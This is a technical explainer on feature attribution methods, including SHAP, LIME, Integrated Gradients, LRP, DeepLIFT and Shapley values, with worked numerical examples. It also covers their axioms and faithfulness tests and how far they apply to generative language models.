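# Feature attribution and its faithfulness tests, from classifiers to generative language models

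## What a feature attribution explains in a classifier

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Each method splits the input into parts, such as the words of a text or the pixels of an image, and gives each part a number for how much it contributed to the output. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers have since applied the methods to language models that write passages of text, where it is less clear what the numbers mean.

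Take the one-line film review "Great movie for a great nap!" Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, gave this sentence to a sentiment classifier, a neural network that labels text as negative, neutral or positive. The classifier missed the joke. It put the probability of "positive" at 0.92, of "neutral" at 0.06 and of "negative" at 0.01. Attanasio and colleagues then ran six attribution methods to explain the "positive" output. Two of them, SHAP and LIME, work by running the classifier on altered copies of the sentence, and they produced these scores:

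| Word | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 |

A positive score means the word pushed the classifier toward "positive", and a negative score means it pushed the other way. The SHAP scores make the mistake easy to understand, because they attribute most of the push toward "positive" to the two occurrences of "great" and none to "nap". The LIME scores are nearly the opposite, with both occurrences of "great" counting against "positive" and "nap" counting for it more than any other word.

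Attanasio and colleagues preferred the SHAP account because it did better on tests of faithfulness, meaning how well an attribution reflects what the model relied on. Such disagreement between methods is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices built into each method that users rarely see. Most of those choices concern the terms below.

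### Features and target scores

A feature is any part of the input that can receive a score. In the nap review, the features are tokens, the units that software splits a text into before a language model processes it. A token is often a whole word, but the exclamation mark is also a token, and an unusual word may be split into several.

The network replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Many attribution methods score each number in the embedding, then add these scores to get the token's score. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) used embeddings of 60 numbers per word, so each of its word scores is a sum of 60 smaller scores.

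An attribution method also needs a single number to explain, the target score. Sarpong and Commey define a model as a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns one real number. A classifier returns one number per class, so the analyst has to pick a class before this definition applies. What a positive or negative attribution means depends on that class. Arras and colleagues explained the review "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre" for the class "very positive", and found a positive attribution for "worthy" and a negative one for "difficult". When they explained other reviews for the class "very negative", words of praise such as "funny" and "thrilling" received negative attributions.

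The analyst must also choose a scale. A worked example in a textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, makes the options concrete. Their classifier is a logistic regression, about the simplest kind there is. It reduces a film review to six features, multiplies each by a weight that it learned in training, and adds the products to a constant called the bias. For a mixed but friendly review of 66 tokens the sum runs as follows:

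| Feature | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Number of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

The products sum to 0.73, and adding the bias of 0.1 gives 0.83. This total is the logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the logit into a probability between 0 and 1, here 0.70 for "positive". The log-probability is the natural logarithm of that probability, about −0.36. It is never above zero, and it gets closer to zero as the probability approaches 1.

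With more than two classes, the classifier computes a logit for each class and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This makes the choice of scale matter more. A word can leave the logit for "positive" unchanged and still lower the probability of "positive" by raising the logit for "negative". That word would score zero in an attribution of the "positive" logit but not in an attribution of the probability.

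### Baselines and attribution scores

The product column in the table is already a feature attribution. An imaginary input whose six features are all zero has a logit equal to the bias, 0.1. The review's logit is 0.83, and the six products add up to the difference, 0.73.

The imaginary input is the baseline, the reference input that stands for the absence of information. An attribution score is then the number that a method assigns to one feature for one output of one model, relative to a baseline. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey, the scores form a list $\phi(f, x, x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, and most methods aim for

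$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

a property called completeness.

What counts as "absence of information" depends on the feature. For the two word counts in the textbook example, zero plausibly means that nothing is there. For the length feature, zero means a review of one token, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the 2.93 is credit for being 66 tokens long instead of one. If the baseline were an average review, a review of average length would get no credit for its length. Sarpong and Commey list several baselines in common use, including the all-zero input, the average input, random samples from the training data, and altered versions of the input such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence.

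They also give a small example in which changing the baseline changes the attribution. The model multiplies two numbers, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1 only because both features change, so a symmetric method gives each of them one half. Against the baseline (1, 0), only the second feature changes, so it gets all the credit. Both attributions are valid for their own comparisons, but a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which comparison the analyst made.

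Logistic regression is unusual in that anyone can read the scores off the weights, but this works only for the logit. On the probability scale, the same review rises from about 0.52 at the baseline to 0.70, and the six products do not add up to that difference because the sigmoid is nonlinear. Explaining the probability requires a rule for dividing the difference among the six features, and several reasonable rules exist. A neural network has many layers of nonlinear functions, so it poses the same problem on every scale. The classical attribution methods are largely different rules for making this division.

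### Local and global explanations

The weight of −5.0 for negative words applies to every review the textbook classifier processes, so it is a global explanation, meaning that it describes the whole model. The product of −10.0 is a local explanation because it applies only to a single review, which contains two negative words. The term "feature attribution" usually refers to local explanations. Some related methods are global, such as SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance over a whole dataset among the features.

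In a neural network, a word's local score need not follow from a fixed weight. Arras and colleagues found that, for the class "very negative", the words "not" and "n't" received negative scores before "waste" or "horrible" and positive scores before "good" or "funny", roughly as a person would expect. Their model was an LSTM, a type of network that transformers have since replaced in most language work, and it chose correctly among five classes only 46.3% of the time. The later transformer that processed the nap review was not obviously better at taking context into account. If the SHAP scores are right, "great" pushed it toward "positive" regardless of the words that followed.

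A local explanation describes what the classifier did, even when the classifier was wrong. The LSTM of Arras and colleagues misjudged the very positive review "it never fails to engage us", and the attribution gave "fails" a strongly negative score. That score is a good clue to what went wrong, though it is no use as an account of the review's meaning.

Two related fields also use the word "attribution". Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input, training-data attribution divides it among the examples the model learned from, and the study of internal circuits divides it among components inside the model, such as neurons or groups of neurons. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that the three differ mainly in perspective and share most of their techniques.

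### What the classifier setting fixes in advance

Anyone applying feature attribution to a classifier has to choose a class, a scale and a baseline. Four other things are already fixed, and the classical methods depend on them so heavily that their inventors rarely needed to mention them.

The classifier returns a single label for the review, so no one has to choose which part of the output to explain.

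The set of features is known before the classifier runs. The nap review, for example, has seven tokens, and any of them may receive a score.

The classifier produces its prediction in one forward pass, a single run from input to output. An analyst who deletes "great" and runs the classifier again sees the entire effect of the deletion, because no later step can amplify or reduce it.

Finally, the reviewer wrote every token of the input, so a high attribution score always falls on text the model did not generate.

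Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, describes this arrangement as a static schema, $x \to f(x)$, and contrasts it with generation, where a process with many steps produces the output. Nguyen acknowledges that even in a classifier, attributions vary with the task and with the criterion for judging them. But the question "which features contributed to this output?" has a fairly definite meaning there, and most arguments are about how to answer it.

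### Text generation as repeated classification

An autoregressive language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts these into probabilities. The model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs again on the longer text. In an illustration from a later draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the next word is "all" with probability 0.44. Once "all" is in place, the word after it is "the" with probability 0.77. The probability of the continuation "all the" is the product of the two, about 0.34. In general, for a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

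$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

At step $t$, the model reads the prompt and the prefix $y_{<t}$, which is the tokens it has already generated. Each step is a classification with the vocabulary as its classes, and the input grows by one token at every step. The probability of the whole generated text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which is one reason log-probabilities are a popular target score for generated text.

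This resemblance is why researchers applied classifier methods to text generation. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that since each step is a classification, any attribution method for classifiers can explain the token produced at that step. Sometimes the match is complete. Jurafsky and Martin describe getting a sentiment label from a language model by giving it the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. An attribution here means the same thing as it did for the film review, because there is one output, the features are the tokens of the prompt, one forward pass is enough, and the model has not yet written anything.

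It is an open question how far the resemblance holds once the response runs past its first token. Walker and Ewetz object to the usual method for longer responses, which scores the prompt separately for each generated token and adds up the scores. The sum omits the prompt's influence through earlier generated tokens, which may be a large share of the total in step-by-step reasoning. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026) argue that most attribution methods come from work on encoders, which process a whole text at once and do not generate any, and that these methods rely on linear approximations that miss the structure of text written from left to right. Nguyen has a more basic objection. A generated token is an output of the model at one step and an input at the next, so "which features contributed to this output?" becomes several questions, and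 a better calculation will not determine which one the analyst meant. All three objections concern longer responses. For a single-token response, the method that Walker and Ewetz propose is equivalent to the ones they criticise.

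## Gradient methods and the requirement that scores add up

Multiplying each feature by its weight explains the logit of a logistic regression exactly. A neural network has no single weight per feature, but the gradient is a close substitute. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the target score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It equals the feature's weight for the logit of a logistic regression, but varies from input to input in a neural network. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all features in one forward and one backward pass.

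In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed saliency maps for image classifiers. Each map shows the absolute value of the gradient of a class's score with respect to each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. Because the absolute value drops the sign, the map cannot separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

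A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ a lot from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts a saver's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the saver put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives that answer:

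$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This is gradient times input, which Ancona and colleagues trace to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), where it was meant to sharpen image maps. For a linear model, it reproduces the product column of the film review table. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the formula implicitly compares the input with a baseline of all zeros. It assumes that the slope at the input stays the same all the way back to zero.

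### Where the slope misleads

That assumption fails on a function of two features,

$$f(a, b) = \min(1, a + b),$$

with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output rises with $a + b$ until it reaches 1, then stays there. Shrikumar and colleagues draw it as a tiny network with one hidden ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well inside the flat region, so both gradients are zero and so are both products of gradient and input. Yet the output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and nothing except $a$ and $b$ changed. This is saturation: the features have already produced their full effect, and a little more or less of either makes no difference.

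Gradient times input can also make the opposite error, as it does for a single ReLU that outputs $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$, the output and the score are both 0. At $x = 10.1$, the output is only 0.1, but the slope is 1, so the score jumps to 10.1. The missing −10 comes from the constant inside the unit, which gets no score because it is not a feature.

It is unclear how often either error matters. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient times input did about as well as a method that corrects both errors. But in a network they trained to detect short patterns in simulated DNA, gradient times input scored weak chance matches too highly. Pramanik and colleagues make the saturation objection to gradient methods for language models, where a token's log-probability can have zero slope in some direction even though a larger step in that direction would change the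 log-probability.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added. This makes image maps less speckled, but it does not fix saturation unless the noise is large, because the gradient is still zero at every noisy copy of (1, 1) where $a + b$ stays above 1.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. The points on the straight line between them are $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the target score changes along this line at the rate

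$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$. The right side is a sum with one term per feature, and the integral of each term is that feature's attribution score:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

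A feature's score is the distance it moves multiplied by its average gradient along the path. Completeness follows from the derivation because the scores are the parts of an integral whose total is the change in output.

On the running example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The sum $a + b$ is $2\alpha$, so both gradients are 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards. The average gradient for each feature is 0.5. Each feature changes by 1, so each score is 0.5, and the scores sum to 1 as required.

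In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With $m = 5$, only the points at 0.2 and 0.4 lie on the slope, so each feature scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8. With $m = 25$, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise checking the total every time and adding points if it is too far off. The total can also be off for reasons that more points do not fix, as Nguyen found in mixture-of-experts models, which switch between subnetworks along the path.

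The method exposed faults in two networks. In one that sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to a flaw in the architecture.

### Moving the baseline

If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) while the function and input stay the same, the output at the baseline is already 1. Feature $a$ does not change between the baseline and the input, so its score is zero. Feature $b$ goes from 0 to 1, but $a + b$ is above 1 everywhere past the baseline, so the gradient for $b$ is zero there and its score is zero too. The scores add up to zero, which is the correct total because $f(1, 1) - f(1, 0) = 0$.

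As with the product $x_1 x_2$ earlier, each attribution is valid for its own baseline. But Integrated Gradients avoids saturation only when the baseline lies outside the flat region.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a target score near zero, so that the attribution scores account for the whole output. They also want the baseline to contain no signal at all, and for images they use black. A near-zero score doesn't guarantee this, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. With that picture as the baseline, some of the attribution would reflect the microscope. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or many shuffled copies of the sequence.

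Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros. No token has that embedding, but they argue it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects that a vector of zeros could lie close to a word with a definite meaning. He prefers the embedding of the "mask" token, which some models learn in training as a stand-in for any hidden word.

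### What the axioms demand

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by first writing down properties, or axioms, that any attribution should have.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ | Gradient times input, whose two zeros miss a change of 1 |
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature scores above or below zero | A zero that comes only from a flat region at the input |
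| Dummy (a second form of sensitivity) | A feature that has no effect on $f$ scores zero | Dividing the total equally among all features |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function give the same scores | Scores that depend on how someone arranged the layers |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores | An explanation of a combined model that contradicts those of its parts |
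| Symmetry | Two features score the same if swapping them never changes $f$ and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline | Favouring $a$ over $b$ in $\min(1, a + b)$ |

Completeness implies the first form of sensitivity, because when only one feature differs, the whole change in the model's output must be attributed to it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) connects linearity with models that vote. If an attribution method is linear, its explanation of the vote is the weighted sum of its explanations of the voters. The paper also lists the requirement that stretching or shifting a feature's scale, and adjusting the model to match, should not change the scores.

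Completeness can produce odd scores when the output has a maximum, as a probability does. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the probability $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$, which equals 0.5 at a baseline where both features are zero. For the input (50, 0), the probability is almost 1 and the first feature scores 0.5. For (100, 100), the probability is still almost 1, so the two features must share the same 0.5 and score 0.25 each. The first feature's score halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles. They recommend explaining the logit instead of the probability.

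Integrated Gradients satisfies everything in the table, but the argument so far doesn't require a straight line. Scores sum correctly along any path from the baseline to the input, as long as each feature moves in only one direction. In the running example, one such path raises $a$ from 0 to 1 and then raises $b$. The output climbs to 1 while $a$ is moving, so $a$ scores 1 and $b$ scores 0. Raising $b$ first reverses the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants. The theorem states that only path methods always satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry, though averaging the scores from several paths can satisfy all the axioms too.

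### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a different picture. It treats the target score as a quantity of "relevance" at the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the input. Each neuron's relevance is split among its inputs in proportion to how much each one contributed to its activation. Let $z_{ij}$ be the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ times the activation of $i$, and let $s_j$ be the sum of all such contributions to $j$ plus the bias of $j$. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the relevance of neuron $i$ is

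$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{s_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_j)}\, R_j,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 with no bias, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) describes this conservation of relevance as the analogue of completeness for a method without a baseline. It is exact only if biases take no share.

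Ancona and colleagues prove that this LRP rule is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with one substitution, followed by multiplication with the input. LRP replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the ratio of the unit's output to its input. For a ReLU, that ratio is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is also its slope. LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, and it gives the same two zeros on $\min(1, a + b)$. The two methods differ with sigmoid units, and LRP does badly. The sigmoid of 0.01 is about 0.5, so the ratio there is about 50, and a few features can receive most of the relevance. Arras and colleagues needed a special rule for multiplication before they could apply LRP to their LSTM.

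DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards, but it splits the output's difference from its baseline value among the features. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input and records how much each neuron's activation changes. For each nonlinear unit, its basic version, the Rescale rule, divides the change in output by the change in input and uses this ratio in place of the slope. The network for the running example computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ and outputs $1 - h$. Between baseline and input, the quantity inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 while $h$ falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is one half. Each feature lowers the quantity inside the ReLU by 1, which lowers $h$ by 0.5 and raises the output by 0.5. Here DeepLIFT gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients, and it computes them in a single backward pass.

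The agreement arises because both methods use average slopes. The ratio is the unit's average slope between the two values, so DeepLIFT averages over each unit separately, while Integrated Gradients averages over the whole network. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the Rescale rule equals Integrated Gradients within one layer. Across several layers the two can differ, because average slopes do not generally obey the chain rule.

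This is also why DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. For nonnegative inputs, the formulas $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - x_2)$ always give the same output. At the input (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT scores the features 1.5 and −0.5 for the first formula and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed the example, argue that credit for an output should not depend on how the function is written. Gradients do not depend on this, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad does not either.

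Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT a good and faster approximation of Integrated Gradients in most of their networks. The exception was an LSTM, which multiplies activations. DeepLIFT can even fail completeness when a network does this. Transformers also multiply activations, in their attention layers, and Enguehard's later tests on transformers are consistent with DeepLIFT having the same problem there. He masked the 20% of words with the highest scores in film reviews and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. With DistilBERT and one set of reviews, the fall averaged 0.170 for DeepLIFT and 0.445 for Integrated Gradients.

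### A path through words

Dimming a photograph halfway to black still leaves a picture, but moving the embedding of "good" halfway to a vector of zeros usually produces a vector that matches no word. A language model has only received the embeddings of actual tokens, so its gradients at these intermediate points may be a poor guide to how it treats language.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it stays near real words. Their algorithm picks one of the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary as an anchor. It then adjusts the anchor's coordinates so that each lies between those of the starting word and the baseline, and repeats the search from the anchor. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and searches for words near each of them. The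 new path still gives a complete attribution, apart from approximation error, but the individual scores change.

Sanyal and Ren reported better results than Integrated Gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and review dataset. Their explanation for the gain is less secure, because the correlation between each path's distance from real words and one of their test results ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine combinations.

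Enguehard objects instead that the path moves every word at once, so even if each point is close to a word, the words together may form a sentence with another meaning. His Sequential Integrated Gradients keeps the rest of the sentence intact and moves one word at a time from the "mask" embedding to its real value. Completeness now holds separately for each word, meaning that the scores for the coordinates of word $i$ sum to $f(x)$ minus the output with only word $i$ masked. The words' scores no longer sum to any overall difference.

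Enguehard does not point out that if a word's total always equals the effect of masking it, one could get the same ranking without gradients by masking each word and running the model again. The saturation problem also returns. For $\min(1, a + b)$ at $a = b = 1$, with zero as the mask, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both score zero.

Even so, the method did well in Enguehard's tests, where the choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the path. These are the average falls in probability for DistilBERT on the same reviews, with a larger fall counting as better:

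| Baseline token | Integrated Gradients | Discretized | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pad" (filler for short texts) | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 |
| "mask" | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |

The bent path does better than the straight one with "pad", the baseline that Sanyal and Ren used, but with "mask" the straight path does better on this measure for all nine combinations of model and dataset. This weakens the claim that the path should stay near real words, though only for sentiment classifiers built on three closely related models from 2018 and 2019.

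### Whether the axioms settle the matter

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted experiments. If an attribution scores badly on a test, the fault may lie with the attribution, the model, or the altered inputs that the test uses. A proof avoids that confusion, but completeness fixes only the total of the scores, not how it is divided among the features. For example, (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are all complete attributions of $\min(1, a + b)$. Symmetry selects the first only because the two features are interchangeable, which most words in a sentence are not.

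Complete scores also do not predict the effect of removing a single feature. In the running example, each feature scores 0.5, but removing one changes the output by 0 and removing both changes it by 1. No pair of scores could match all of these effects, because each score would have to be 0 and the two would have to sum to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the scores from gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and removing one feature at a time match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. Nguyen cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing at some tasks.

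The dispute is easiest to see on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which both 2017 papers discuss. At the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, the output is 1, and Integrated Gradients gives all of it to $x_1$, the smaller value, which limits the output. Shrikumar and colleagues call this kind of result misleading, since the output would be zero if $x_2$ were zero. They devised a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, that gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues note that another method satisfying their axioms also gives one half each, and they call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

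The DNA experiment provides some evidence for the even split. One label required two different patterns to be present together. Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of them, and RevealCancel corrected this. That favours the even split if the goal is to find everything the output depended on. The answer that singles out $x_1$ is better for deciding which value to raise, because raising $x_2$ would do nothing. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which attribution is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

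The other method Sundararajan and colleagues mention changes the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over every possible order. This average is the feature's Shapley value, and computing it requires no gradients, only the model's outputs with some features present and others absent.

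## Removing a feature: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Methods that need only a model's outputs work on any model, including decision trees, which have no useful gradients. The simplest one removes a single feature, runs the model again and records how far the target score falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without feature } i).$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to check whether an image classifier recognised an object or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature inside the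 network responded to lettering on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel.

Occlusion can give misleading scores when features can substitute for one another. On the running example, $\min(1, a + b)$ at (1, 1), it gives both features zero, as Sequential Integrated Gradients did. On the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), it gives too much credit instead. Removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, although removing both changes the output by only 1. Occlusion always starts from the full input, and a method has to remove several features at once to do better.

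### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of one input:

1. Represent the input as a list of switches, one per word, each set to 1 for present or 0 for absent. For an image, use one switch per patch of similar pixels.
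2. Draw a number at random, keep that many words, also chosen at random, and remove the rest. In an image, turn the removed patches grey.
3. Run the classifier on this copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Give the copy a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. After $N$ copies, select at most $K$ words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. Then fit a linear model on those words by weighted least squares.
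6. Report the coefficients as the attribution scores.

The sampling and the weights together decide which altered copies the linear model has to match, since drawing a copy twice as often has the same effect as doubling its weight. In the running example, $\min(1, a + b)$, there are four possible copies. The output is 0 for the empty copy, which has both features missing, and 1 for the other three. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives each feature 0.5. If the full input has weight 1, each copy with one feature missing 0.5 and the empty copy 0.1, each feature scores 0.2. As the weight of the empty copy shrinks towards zero, LIME's scores approach zero, which is the score occlusion gives both features.

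With the unequal weights, the scores sum to 0.4 although the output changed by 1, so LIME does not satisfy completeness. Its linear model predicts 0.67 for the empty copy, but the true output is 0. A user who changes $\sigma$ can therefore change the explanation without changing the classifier.

LIME can still expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. The high-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the "Atheism" class.

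Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits of LIME. Switching patches on and off cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone is in every patch. If the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will describe it well. They suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the classifier on the sampled copies and showing the user the result.

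### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Applied to a model, the members are features and the earnings are the target score. Let $v(S)$ be the target score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

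where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already present. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

With two features there are only two orders. For $\min(1, a + b)$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros:

| Order | Added by $a$ | Added by $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | 1 | 0 |
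| $b$, then $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients gave the same scores. The two methods come apart on $f(a, b) = ab^2$, again at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The output stays at 0 until both features are present, so whichever feature comes last adds 1, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. For Integrated Gradients, the gradients at the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ are $b^2 = \alpha^2$ for $a$ and $2ab = 2\alpha^2$ for $b$, so

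$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_b = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Both attributions sum to 1, so both are complete. Shapley values use only the outputs at the four points where each feature is fully present or fully absent. At those points $ab^2$ and $ab$ are identical, so the square has no effect on the Shapley values. Without the square the two methods would agree, as *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains for products such as $ab$.

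*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that, in general, when the output is a product of powers of features and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents and the Shapley value divides it equally. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ at (2, 2), Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 and the Shapley value gives it one half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal split intuitively wrong here, though they doubt that any single method is best for every purpose. Their objection is stronger for features that can take intermediate values, such as a dose or a length, than for words, which are either present in the input or absent.

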